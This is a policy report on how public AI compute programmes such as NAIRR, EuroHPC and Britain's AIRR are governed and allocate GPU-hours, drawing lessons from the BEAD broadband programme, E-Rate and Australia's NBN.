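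How easily a programme can change depends partly on who does what in it. BEAD's money passes through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The main compute programmes divide the work differently.

| | BEAD | NAIRR | EuroHPC | Britain's AIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the money | NTIA, then the states | NSF, while partners supply the computing | The EU and participating countries | The science ministry |
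| Selects projects | States, with NTIA's approval | NSF and its partners | The joint undertaking and host countries, each for its own share | UKRI, and two government units for their own shares |
| Operates | Internet providers | The partners, with a coordinating centre | Host supercomputing centres | Host universities |
| Audits | Commerce's inspector general and GAO | NSF's inspector general and GAO | European Court of Auditors | National Audit Office |

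### How BEAD's money reaches a provider

Congress approved BEAD's $42.45 billion in November 2021. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of NTIA's Review of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program's* (2026) describes how states get the money. Each state started with $100 million, and a formula divided most of the rest according to how many unserved and high-cost locations each one had. To get its share, a state had to send NTIA a letter of intent, a request for planning funds, a five-year action plan and a two-volume initial proposal. It then heard challenges to the map and chose providers. At that point it could receive a fifth of its funds, and the rest once NTIA approved a final proposal.

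Congress fixed the total and the formula, but NTIA wrote many of the conditions in a notice of May 2022. For example, Congress told states to favour "priority broadband projects", and NTIA defined these as projects that use fibre from end to end. NTIA also added conditions on labour practices, climate risks and consultation with local communities. NTIA's conditions were easier to change than the formula because the agency could replace its own notice.

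### The rewrite of June 2025

In March 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered a review of the programme, and on 6 June NTIA replaced much of the 2022 notice. States had to drop the conditions on labour, climate and open access. They also had 90 days to cancel their provisional awards and hold another round of bidding, open to every qualifying technology, in which low cost mattered most.

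Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule*, a law firm's note to investors, describes what happened to states that had nearly finished. Louisiana had a preliminary list of providers and a plan for its full $1.36 billion. After the new round it expected to spend $498 million on about 124,000 locations, and some parishes that had been due to get fibre may now get satellite service. Delaware needed only $13.4 million of its roughly $100 million because Verizon and Comcast offered to do the work and pay part of the cost. Colorado went from about 70 per cent fibre in its early plans to about half satellite.

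Four days after the notice came out, Senator Michael Bennet asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether the notice was legally a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required NTIA to send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it could take effect, which NTIA had not done. After receiving a rule, Congress has 60 days to use a fast procedure to reject it.

The act defines a rule as an agency statement about the future that implements or prescribes law or policy. It exempts statements about one named party, an agency's own staff, or internal procedures that barely affect outsiders. In December 2025, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that the BEAD notice was a rule and that NTIA should have submitted it, because the notice applied to all 56 states and territories and changed who could win a grant. The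 Commerce Department gave no substantive reply to GAO's requests for its views.

The opinion did not stop the programme. According to Cooley, courts cannot enforce the act's submission requirement, and Congress was unlikely to reject the rule because President Trump could veto any attempt to overturn his own policy. By then NTIA had also approved 26 states' plans under the new terms. Cooley saw a risk that providers who had lost their awards would sue on other grounds, but the review procedure gave states and providers little protection against a rewrite that the president supported.

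### Whether the rewrite saved money and time

The administration argues that the old conditions made BEAD slow and expensive and had no basis in the law. In its reply to the inspector general, NTIA called them "regulatory red tape and extralegal mandates" and pointed out that the Biden administration had not connected a single household through BEAD. The new leadership set a 90-day deadline for the states and another for itself, and let wireless and satellite companies compete with fibre. It says these changes saved $21 billion, about half of the programme's funding.

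That figure overstates what the rewrite saved. It is the money left over from the states' allocations under their final plans. Some would have been left over under the old rules too, which let states spend a surplus on things like workforce training and telehealth. StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* quotes Michael Santorelli, who directs a telecommunications policy institute at New York Law School, as saying that companies kept extending their networks while BEAD was being planned. The homes those networks reached no longer needed a grant under either set of rules. A fair estimate would compare the old and new bids for the same homes.

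The cheaper service also may not match fibre everywhere. GAO notes that satellite service may not work under heavy tree cover and that fixed wireless, which reaches a building by radio, may not reach valleys. Still, some of the saving must be real. Where satellite can serve a remote house adequately for a fraction of the cost of fibre, paying for fibre leaves less money to connect everyone else.

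BEAD made its first connection on 14 May 2026, in Ogallala, Nebraska, 342 days after the rewrite. Free State Foundation's *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location* (2026), which is sympathetic to the rewrite, puts the connection at 1,641 days after the law was signed. The provider used fixed wireless on unlicensed frequencies, which NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, said was no accident.

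The new deadlines probably sped things up, although NTIA did not always meet its own. States had submitted 53 final proposals by the end of October 2025, according to Commerce OIG's *NTIA Broadband Programs* (2026). By 9 February 2026, 101 days later, NTIA had approved 50, according to its *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026), so at least three had waited longer than NTIA's 90-day deadline. The last approvals came in late August. For Louisiana, Nevada and Delaware, which had to redo their awards, the rewrite may well have delayed the first connection. GAO expects BEAD's construction to finish in 2030 or later.

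### The $21 billion without a settled use

The states complained most about the money they had not spent. In December 2025, 164 state legislators signed a letter asking the Commerce Department to release everything their states had been promised. That month, Roth said NTIA was "operating under the assumption" that states would keep their savings, and the agency promised guidance in early 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves 9 BEAD Plans, Promises Early 2026 Guidance on Non-Deployment Funds* (2025).

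NTIA repeatedly delayed the guidance. It held three listening sessions with more than 1,700 attendees, then announced on 6 March that it needed more time to study the comments (NTIA, 2026). In June Roth told a House subcommittee to expect the guidance "this summer". On 3 September the agency allowed another round of bidding, for places that earlier rounds had missed or that had lost their expected service when another programme's provider defaulted. It left all other uses to later guidance. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that three Republican senators had asked for such a round in March, so NTIA faced pressure from both parties.

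The extra round will use only part of the money. *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (Neenan, 2026) reports that as much as $2.4 billion could be available, while Santorelli's institute initially estimated $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That leaves roughly $12 billion to $19 billion without a settled use. States received their lists of tentatively eligible locations in early November. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) describes a nine-month process from that point, which would end in about August 2027.

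An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold the surplus from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Cooley calculates that Colorado could lose about $406 million, which it had planned to spend on purposes such as training broadband workers. If a compute programme ends a year with a large unspent balance, the government could likewise attach conditions to that money that have nothing to do with compute. This is a reason to decide at the start what happens to any surplus.

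### What the auditors missed

The inspector general examined NTIA's reviews of 18 of the 56 grants and found a problem in at least one step of every review. For 11 of the five-year plans, the reviewers had not fully documented how they reached their conclusions. In some cases a regional director had approved a proposal in a meeting or through a messaging app, leaving no record. NTIA could not show that any of the reviewers had received the required training, and contractors who did some of the work said they got only a walk-through of the written procedures.

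The auditors chose the 18 grants partly for their risk, so the results may not be typical, and missing paperwork doesn't show that NTIA approved a bad plan. But Commerce OIG concluded that the review process was inadequate and that NTIA had not supervised it properly.

The reviews took a long time as well.

| What the state submitted | Average days in review |
|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 130 |
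| Request for planning funds | 60 |
| Five-year action plan | 36 |
| Initial proposal, volume 1 | 92 |
| Initial proposal, volume 2 | 211 |

These averages include the time states took to answer NTIA's comments. Reviewers had a deadline only for the action plans, 30 business days, and they missed it for 10 of the 18 plans. Even so, reviewing the action plans was the quickest step. The deadline may have helped, but an action plan was probably also easier to judge than a proposal for spending a billion dollars. NTIA attributed the delays to the FCC's map arriving late and to long exchanges with states whose submissions fell short.

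The auditors had trouble getting access to NTIA's records. In May 2024 they asked for read-only access to the agency's review system, which had no read-only setting until they requested one. They received a copy without the internal messages in July and a fuller copy in August, but in November the agency's lawyers were still deciding which documents the auditors could see. NTIA's current leadership has promised to provide everything that future audits require.

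By the time the audit appeared on 30 April 2026, the rewrite had replaced many of the conditions NTIA had used to review the plans. The inspector general had found similar weaknesses in NTIA's tribal broadband programme in April 2024, before this audit started. The audit took 21 months, about a third of the life of a chip that lasts five years. For compute, a short published report every quarter would be more useful than a thorough one after two years. It could list the applications received, the days each took, the GPU-hours granted and the hours used. The inspector general could have its own login from the start.

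### NAIRR after the pilot

NAIRR's pilot ran on government machines and donations from companies. The new operations centre gives the programme a more permanent organisation. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and they will gradually take over suitable parts of the pilot. NSF describes this as a move to "long-term national infrastructure".

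NSF's $35 million for the centre, or $7 million a year, pays for coordination. The pilot's pool was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips in 2025, and renting that many at the median advertised price of $3.92 an hour per chip would cost about $170 million a year. If its main suppliers withdrew, the centre could afford to replace only a small fraction of what they provide. Private partners have their own reasons for taking part, which could change when chips are scarce and paying customers are waiting.

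NAIRR also appears to have no law of its own. Members of both parties introduced a bill to establish it, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 and again in 2025. Without such a law, NSF can change who is eligible, and nobody has to supply any particular number of GPU-hours. The programme's political support is hard to judge. The pilot started under President Biden and survived the change of administration. The centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that its work fits the Genesis Mission, President Trump's initiative on AI for science. Fitting in with the president's initiative is sensible for an organisation that depends on federal money, but the next president may have a different one.

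BEAD was created by law, yet NTIA could still change it by notice, so a law alone would not protect NAIRR from change. A law would matter most if it set the kinds of rules that NTIA could change in BEAD, such as who may apply and what happens to awards already made.

### EuroHPC's shared control

The European Commission and the participating countries jointly govern and fund EuroHPC, and host centres run the machines. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes EuroHPC as the clearest existing case in computing of what the political economist Elinor Ostrom called nested enterprises, where local bodies manage their own affairs inside a larger one.

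Sharing control among several countries makes sudden reversals harder. NTIA changed BEAD by publishing a notice, while EuroHPC needed amendments to an EU regulation before it could set up AI Factories and then Gigafactories. A new government in one country can withdraw from a project or refuse to host a machine, but it cannot cancel the programme for the other countries.

Shared control causes delay. The Commission proposed the Gigafactories amendment in 2025, but the tender did not open until the end of July 2026. Member states' budget procedures then pushed back the deadlines for bids. Shared control suits buildings and power supplies better than chips, because delays like this do more harm to chips.

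### Britain's division of labour and the Edinburgh reversal

In Britain the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) decides how much to spend and on what. UKRI, the research funder, runs most of the calls for projects. Universities such as Bristol house and operate the machines but have little say over whether there will be another. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, are each to have a share of AIRR and decide how to use it.

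In October 2023 the UK's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million supercomputer. In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled it, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), because its predecessor had announced the projects without setting aside the money. Ten months later Labour revived the Edinburgh project. The government has promised up to £750 million for a new national service there, with a machine due to start in 2027 (DSIT, *UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025).

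The cancellation had a reasonable basis, since stopping an unfunded project costs less before anyone orders the hardware than after. But the new budget is almost as large as the old one, so the reversal seems to have achieved little except delay, unless the new service covers more than the old plan did. Edinburgh's current machine, ARCHER2, opened fully in November 2021. If its working life is five years, it ended last month, before the replacement is due. The university will have to keep ARCHER2 running longer or leave researchers without a machine.

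Isambard-AI, by contrast, went ahead. The University of Bristol had a contract with the manufacturer from October 2023, and crews were already installing equipment when the government changed.

DSIT now promises a "multi-year funding model" with regular replacement of machines. This would be an improvement, because most of Britain's public research computers were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months of the roadmap's publication in July 2025. But the roadmap is a statement of policy, which a later government can replace. Its spending on AIRR is due to rise to more than £300 million in 2029, and Britain has to hold a general election by August of that year, so the largest payments are the most exposed to another change of policy.

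### Which commitments survive a change of government

Another American broadband programme shows that the effect of a cancellation depends heavily on how much money has already been paid out. The Digital Equity Act funded work such as training people to use the internet. In May 2025, at President Trump's direction, the Commerce Department cancelled 58 grants under the act, worth $806 million in total. The recipients had drawn about $4 million, or half of 1 per cent. Recipients of an earlier set of planning grants had already received and spent $46.6 million of the $53.7 million awarded.

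Congress had reserved at least $95 million of the programme for tribes and other native groups, which protected that money from the cancellation. But NTIA later decided to reject the native applications still under review and start again with a new call, despite the time these groups had spent applying.

| Commitment when the government changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement without a budget | Edinburgh supercomputer | Cancelled, then revived |
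| Grants awarded but mostly unspent | Digital equity | Cancelled |
| Money voted by law, with conditions set by an agency | BEAD | Money kept, conditions rewritten |
| A share reserved by law for one group | Digital equity for native groups | Money kept, applications rejected |
| A signed contract with construction under way | Isambard-AI | Completed |

These are single cases, and politics explains part of each result. Isambard-AI might have survived without a contract if ministers had liked it enough. Even so, the pattern suggests that researchers should give more weight to how much of the money is already under contract than to the size of the announcement.

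A sponsor can get this protection by signing the contract for the whole machine early and agreeing to a cancellation fee. A new government could still cancel, but it would have to pay the fee. The sponsor doesn't need to take delivery of the chips before the building is ready.

### Whether users should govern the machines

Garrido-Merchán criticises these bodies for a different reason, which is that their users don't govern them. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without a private owner or a state regulator. One feature shared by the lasting ones was that most people affected by the rules could take part in changing them. He argues that NAIRR and EuroHPC both fall short of this because administrators decide who is eligible and who gets time.

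NAIRR's new centre will have a user forum and channels for feedback, and DSIT plans a Compute Community Forum of operators, experts and users to help set purchasing priorities. Users will be able to advise both programmes but not vote on their decisions.

It is less clear that users should have a say in the rules. Ostrom studied shared resources that are hard to keep people out of, and where one person's use leaves less for the rest. GPU-hours do run out, but a supercomputer's operator can easily keep people off it by closing their accounts. Garrido-Merchán himself cites research that describes compute as excludable. Unlike a fishery, a public machine therefore doesn't need its users' agreement to prevent overuse.

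The users of public compute also don't pay for it. In the lasting communities Ostrom studied, what people took was in line with what they contributed in money or work. The REA's cooperatives fit this pattern because the farmers who elected the board also repaid the loan through their bills. Even so, the REA, as lender, kept much of the control, including approval of each cooperative's managers. Researchers who vote on how to use a machine that taxpayers bought have a weaker claim to the final say.

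If each user of America's shared national computers had one vote, researchers at the most research-intensive universities could reach a two-thirds majority on their own, and might well choose rules that suit large, experienced groups. A small college that has never had an account would have no vote. Administrators can neglect such colleges too, but a minister can order them not to.

User control would not have prevented the reversals either, because an elected board at Edinburgh could have decided how to share the new machine's time but not whether the Treasury would pay for the machine.

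User control is easiest to defend on a smaller scale. Users are the first to notice when queues are too long or a rule makes no sense, and a programme could let them fix such problems without asking a ministry. They can also run large projects within an allocation. The researchers in BigScience, an open collaboration, built the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on a public supercomputer and decided among themselves how to do it. Britain already plans to let two government units divide their own shares of AIRR, and it could do the same for a research community.

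A small trial could give an elected panel a tenth of Isambard-AI's time, about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, to award for two years. Half the panel's seats would go to people from institutions that have never had an allocation, and UKRI would award the remaining hours as usual. If the panel brought in more newcomers than UKRI, left no more hours unused and funded work that outside reviewers judged equally good, it would deserve a larger share. No such comparison seems to exist yet, so the argument for user self-government rests mostly on evidence from fisheries and irrigation.

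### A checklist of protections

Each protection makes it harder for a government to wreck a programme, but also to improve it. A later parliament can repeal most of them, but only openly and sometimes at a financial cost. The sums below are for a machine like Isambard-AI, which costs about £300 million over five years.

| Protection | What it guards against | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the money for a machine's whole life when ordering it | Cancellation halfway, or a machine nobody can afford to run | Ministers can't move the £300 million, even if renting becomes much cheaper |
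| Publish the selection criteria and keep them fixed during each call | Changes that favour particular applicants | A sudden need has to wait for the next call, unless some hours are held back |
| Apply new rules only to new awards | Repeating work, as Louisiana and Nevada had to | A poor award runs to its end, which can be a year for a large British grant |
| Decide in advance where unspent money goes | A surplus that sits idle or becomes a bargaining tool | Better uses that appear later need a formal change |
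| Set deadlines for the agency as well as for applicants | Reviews that last 211 days | Reviewers will rush some decisions |
| Give auditors a login from the first day | Audits that arrive after the programme has changed | Officials have to record decisions they would rather settle in a meeting |
| Require six months' notice before a donor withdraws | Projects that lose their computing halfway through | Some companies will donate less, or nothing |
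| Set aside money for an exit plan | Researchers who lose data and unfinished work | About £7.5 million, or six months of running costs, that buys no new computing |

An exit plan should include funding and state who will keep the data, how long current projects may continue and which university can take the chips. The operator should write it before the machine opens to users.

A commitment to fund chips probably needs to cover only one generation of machines, while the commitment to the site and its power supply can be much longer. A government that wants to keep some freedom can set aside part of the annual budget to rent computing capacity, but that part will be the easiest for the next government to cut.

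## Setting the rules of access

Fixed selection criteria help applicants only if the criteria are sensible. A programme has to decide who is eligible, how it ranks applicants, what they pay, how much compute one project may hold and what users must do in return. Broadband regulators have decades of experience with such rules.

### Equal terms on Australia's network

Under open access, a network's owner must serve every qualifying retailer on equal terms. Australia's NBN Co sells only to retailers, which then sell connections to households. A newcomer with a hundred customers buys from the same wholesale price list as Telstra, the former telephone monopoly.

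Small retailers were at a disadvantage even though every retailer paid the same prices. NBN Co had planned 14 points where retailers could connect to its network. The competition regulator thought this would give NBN Co a monopoly over the links between cities, and recommended 121 points instead. Telstra already had links to most of those places, while a small retailer had to lease them, often to reach a few customers. Internode, a mid-sized retailer, warned that the change would push companies to merge, and at the end of 2011 it agreed to sell itself to a larger rival. Four companies came to dominate the market. Equal terms did nothing to prevent the mergers, though some would surely have happened anyway.

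NBN Co also charged retailers for the capacity their customers shared, so a retailer could save money by buying too little and letting connections slow down in the evening. In 2017, during a price war, NBN Co's chief executive admitted that 15 per cent of users had poor service. The company could ease that shortage by charging less for capacity, because the network could carry more traffic. Cutting the price of GPU-hours wouldn't ease a shortage on a supercomputer, because it wouldn't create more of them.

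### Whether E-Rate's paperwork kept poor schools out

The American E-Rate programme, which Congress established in 1996, pays part of what schools and libraries spend on internet connections. By design, it pays a larger share where pupils are poor or the school is rural.

| Share of pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches | Urban discount | Rural discount |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 20% | 25% |
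| 1–19% | 40% | 50% |
| 20–34% | 50% | 60% |
| 35–49% | 60% | 70% |
| 50–74% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% or more | 90% | 90% |

On a $10,000 bill, the richest city schools pay $8,000 and the poorest pay $1,000. Rural schools pay less than city schools with the same share of poor pupils only when that share is below half.

To get the discount, a school describes what it needs on one form, waits at least 28 days for bids, and chooses a supplier mainly on price. It then files a second form to claim the discount and further ones to receive the money. For many years, some schools also needed an approved technology plan. A large district can employ someone to do all this, but in a small one the work may fall to the head teacher.

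GAO estimated in 2009 that more than four in five eligible public schools took part in the US E-rate programme, compared with about half of libraries and roughly one in eight private schools. Schools and libraries that stayed out gave complexity as one reason, although a small private school also has less to gain from a discount. *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Goolsbee and Guryan, 2006) studied every public school in California and found that the subsidy raised investment in internet connections considerably, but that rural schools responded much less than urban ones.

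The paperwork doesn't seem to have kept out poor schools in general, since many of them belong to big city districts with administrative staff. It probably did deter small and rural applicants, including some the discounts were meant to favour. But rural schools may also have had fewer suppliers to choose from, which makes the California result weaker evidence that paperwork deterred them.

E-Rate's eligibility rules prevented many tribal libraries from applying until the regulator changed them in 2022, because the programme took its definition of a library from a law on state library grants. A compute programme that borrows its list of eligible organisations from an existing research funder could similarly exclude non-profit safety laboratories or community colleges.

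### Why GPU-hours need rationing

Equal terms are enough on a network with spare capacity because nobody has to choose between customers. But free GPU-hours attract far more requests than any machine can meet. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for their share of Britain's AIRR in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI supplies about 38 million a year if its chips are busy 80 per cent of the time, so start-ups alone requested about 21 months of the whole machine's output.

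Most operators combine several ways of allocating hours rather than giving everyone the same number. An equal split among a thousand research groups would give each about 38,000 hours a year, far more than some could use and far too few for others. Operators can pick the best proposals, but this takes up reviewers' time and favours people who write applications well. Charging discourages careless requests but shuts out groups without money. Serving people in order of arrival is quick but favours whoever hears about the call first. A lottery is easy to run and impartial, but on its own it gives a bad project the same chance as a good one.

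Operators can also divide a machine's capacity by quota. Singapore's national supercomputing centre sets aside 5 per cent for small firms and start-ups, 5 per cent for training and 15 per cent for projects outside the main national research programme, according to NSCC Singapore's *Resource Allocation Policy*. Quotas keep large users from crowding out small ones, but one group's share can sit idle while another queues.

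When E-Rate ran short of money for wiring inside schools, it ranked applicants by need. It funded the schools with the highest discounts first, and some of them replaced their equipment every year while slightly better-off schools got nothing. The regulator limited each school to two years of funding in every five, and in 2014 it changed to a fixed budget per pupil. Ranking by need requires a cap, because without one the neediest applicants can keep claiming funds before others receive any.

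### The routes now on offer

The British, American and European programmes all check small requests quickly and decide large ones by competition. For AIRR's Gateway route, a staff member at UKRI or the science ministry checks that a project is in scope and would benefit from the machine. The aim is to give users access within two months. Europe's equivalent takes two working days and involves no competition, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025).

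NAIRR's "start-up" route is for researchers starting a project, not for young companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trial of up to three months on one machine, with a decision within two weeks. In January 2026, NAIRR added sandboxes, which are isolated environments for experimenting, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*.

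| Route | Who can apply | Size and length | How the programme chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | UK organisations, mainly first-time users | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, 3 months | Light check by staff |
| AIRR Innovator (closed January 2026) | UK researchers and firms | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours, 6 months | Applicants review one another, then part-lottery |
| AIRR open access (closed July 2026) | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000–1.4 million GPU-hours, 6 or 12 months | Applicants review one another, then part-lottery |
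| AIRR share for Sovereign AI (round closed) | UK AI start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | A government unit applies four criteria |
| NAIRR research | US universities, non-profits, public bodies and some small firms | No stated maximum, 12 months | Monthly peer review, then matching to a machine |
| NAIRR classroom | US courses and short training | Depends on the class | Similar to research |
| NAIRR sandbox | Anyone exploring AI | Isolated test environment | Access through the NAIRR portal |
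| EuroHPC Playground | Small firms and new industrial users | Small allocations, 1–3 months | First come, first served |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, 1–3 months | First come, first served |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Industrial users | Over 50,000 GPU-hours, up to a year | Evaluation after a cut-off date |
| EuroHPC AI for science | Researchers, public bodies and firms in EU projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours, 6 months | Peer review, then order of arrival |
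| EuroHPC Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Consortia led by a European company | Up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC capacity, 1 year | One winner |

IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists awards in node-hours rather than GPU-hours. A node is one computer in the larger machine, often with four GPUs. At four GPUs per node, the science route offers 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours, so its smallest award is eight times the size of a British newcomer's award.

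### Who is eligible

All three programmes accept a fairly wide range of organisations. AIRR accepts charities, hospitals and companies as well as universities. NAIRR accepts start-ups and small businesses that already hold federal grants. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* even list Britain among the countries whose researchers can use some of the older European machines.

The conditions for individuals are narrower. To lead a project on AIRR's larger routes, an academic must be a lecturer or equivalent and have a contract or similar tie that outlasts the project. Many postdoctoral researchers don't qualify, even though they often do the work. However, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* allows research software engineers to lead projects on the Innovator route on the same terms as other academics.

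Applicants also need their own funding for research costs other than compute. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them to have existing funding for the research itself, and AIRR gives no cash either. Free GPU-hours are of little use to a group that can't pay anyone to use them. This favours groups that have already won grants, even where access is formally open to all.

The *AI open access call* scores applicants on their previous use of GPUs and on whether their research has reached the point where it needs more. This sensibly avoids giving 1.4 million GPU-hours to someone who has never run a job, but a newcomer would have to start with a Gateway award, which can take two months to arrive and three to use. To finish one before the July 2026 deadline, a group might have had to apply by mid-February. A programme could avoid this problem by announcing its large calls at least six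 months ahead.

Reserving time for particular users leaves less for everyone else. Before the government doubled it in June, the start-up share was worth about £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. At 80 per cent utilisation, Isambard-AI costs about £1.57 per GPU-hour, so £20 million would cover nearly 13 million hours, a third of its yearly supply. At market rents, the same sum would buy about 7 million hours. Doubling the share takes it to between a third and two-thirds of Isambard-AI's hours, unless the extra time comes from new machines. By comparison, the whole open access call had 8 million GPU-hours. Ministers may have good reasons to favour start-ups, but they should publish such reserves in GPU-hours so that researchers can see what is left.

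### How programmes rank applicants

AIRR used an independent panel for an earlier science call, according to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). AIRR has since switched to distributed peer review, in which applicants score one another's proposals. Astronomers adopted this method for allocating telescope time after some panels had as many as 150 proposals to read.

UKRI gives each applicant up to five proposals to review and rejects the application of anyone who doesn't finish on time. To keep applicants from marking down rivals, UKRI puts proposals into separate pools, each with its own budget, and applicants score only proposals that are not competing with theirs. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, UKRI can also reject applicants who give consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores.

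Five reviewers' scores can separate a strong proposal from a weak one, but not two good ones. Suppose each reviewer's score typically misses a proposal's true quality by one star out of five. The average of five scores then misses by about 0.45 stars. If one proposal is half a star better than another, the worse one will still score higher about one time in five.

The best argument for UKRI's partial lottery is that review scores are too uncertain to separate close applications. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers after review. The top tier has priority, and UKRI can draw lots among the middle tier until the compute hours run out. Ranking applications by hundredths of a star would imply precision that the scores lack, and with a draw officials don't have to invent reasons for close decisions. The lottery should not decide between proposals that reviewers can reliably tell apart, and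 the tiers need to be wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in the scores.

Distributed review moves work from the agency to the applicants. Five careful reviews might take two working days, on top of writing the application. A large laboratory can spare that time more easily than a lecturer with a full teaching load, much as large school districts coped better with E-Rate's forms. UKRI could ask for fewer reviews from people requesting the smallest awards.

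NAIRR proposals are under three pages long, and at least two volunteers review each one. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines. Every supplier has a representative on the committee, including the companies that donate computing. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only government machines can ask to hide their proposals from the other partners. This protects a researcher who is studying a donor's product, but the researcher loses access to what the companies provide.

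Some applicants skip the ranking. Winners of certain European Innovation Council awards get priority on EuroHPC's industrial routes without another evaluation, according to ADR Association (2025). This saves time, but the award is a poor substitute for that evaluation if the contest only looked for promising businesses and didn't test whether they need a supercomputer.

### What users pay

Academics pay nothing on any of these routes. For companies, the rules resemble E-Rate's sliding discounts. Small AI firms use EuroHPC's AI Factories for free, while other industrial users can pay for what they use, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, one of the European supercomputers.

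AIRR instead limits the share of a company's project costs that free compute can cover, and the company has to pay the rest itself. On the Gateway route, compute can cover up to 70 per cent of a small firm's eligible costs for industrial research, 60 per cent for a medium-sized firm and 50 per cent for a large one. For work closer to a product, the limits are 45, 35 and 25 per cent.

| Award to a small firm | Value at £1.57 per GPU-hour | Firm's own share, industrial research | Firm's own share, work closer to a product |
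|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | £15,700 | £6,700 | £19,200 |
| 1.4 million GPU-hours | £2.2 million | £940,000 | £2.7 million |

UKRI may value the hours differently, but at any realistic price a start-up that has raised little money could not afford the largest award. A firm can count spending it would have made anyway, such as engineers' salaries, so the rule does more to check that a company has a real project than to raise money for the programme.

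The operator could encourage academics to use compute at quieter times by varying how much of their allocation each hour uses up. If it deducted two hours for each hour used in the weeks before a big conference, and half an hour for each hour used in August, people with flexible work would move it. This wouldn't put poor departments at a disadvantage to rich ones, because both would draw on allocations they had received free. The operator could set the rates from last year's queues. It would still need a separate way to decide who gets an allocation.

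### Small grants or large ones

The limit on a single project does more than any other rule to determine how many people a machine serves. At 80 per cent utilisation, Isambard-AI's yearly supply is

5,448 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 38.2 million GPU-hours

The available hours are enough for about 3,800 grants of 10,000 hours or 27 of 1.4 million, so each of the largest grants displaces 140 small ones. This assumes 80 per cent utilisation. Each ten-percentage-point change in utilisation would add or remove enough hours for more than three of the largest grants.

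Citation data favour the small grants. If the relationship that Chen and colleagues found between computing power and citations held for grants, giving one project 140 times the compute would raise its paper's citation ranking by 7.5 percentile points. The same compute could instead support 140 separate small projects. But unconnected small projects could not replace one experiment that needs hundreds of related training runs.

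Many small grants also need more support staff than a few large ones. If every newcomer needs two days of an engineer's time, 3,800 of them would keep about 35 engineers busy all year. Supporting 27 large projects for 20 days each would take fewer than three. A programme that can't hire 35 engineers will not get useful projects from all 3,800 newcomers.

Mixing grant sizes within a year would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. Giving 1,000 newcomers 10,000 hours each, 100 projects 100,000 each and 12 large projects 1.4 million each would use 36.8 million hours. The remaining 1.4 million could cover urgent requests, such as a safety test of a newly released model. The large projects would still take 44 per cent of the machine's hours, and the newcomers would need about nine engineers. Planners can adjust the mix once they know which grants went unused.

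A cap on total hours does not limit how many GPUs a project can use at once. A team with 1.4 million hours could run 2,000 GPUs for 29 days, or 160 for a year. The first option would occupy more than a third of the machine for a month and make other users wait. AIRR imposes usage quotas on its large projects to keep access predictable. These quotas are fair to other users but could rule out the few experiments that need many connected chips, which are also the hardest to rent elsewhere. An operator could schedule two or three weeks a year for such jobs and announce them in advance so other users can plan around them.

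EuroHPC has gone furthest in concentrating its computing hours. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered one project up to 2.5 per cent of total capacity for a year to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A private company had to lead, and applicants needed a record of building models with over 100 billion parameters (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, 2026). The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

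This is not an excessive share of the system. One of AIRR's largest awards would take nearly 4 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly hours. The bigger risk is that everything depends on one team. An earlier European contest for large models chose four winners from 94 proposals, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. Splitting the new award among four teams would have guarded against one team's failure, but none of them could have trained as large a model for as long. A compromise would be to give several teams a few weeks each, then the rest of the year to whichever had the best early results.

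### What users owe in return

NAIRR requires its researchers to make their results openly available and report on progress. EuroHPC's AI Factory users must generally acknowledge the machine in publications, help with publicity events and file a final report. The winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge must release its model's parameters and design. The release is a fair exchange for public money, since anyone can then build on the model, including researchers who lost the competition.

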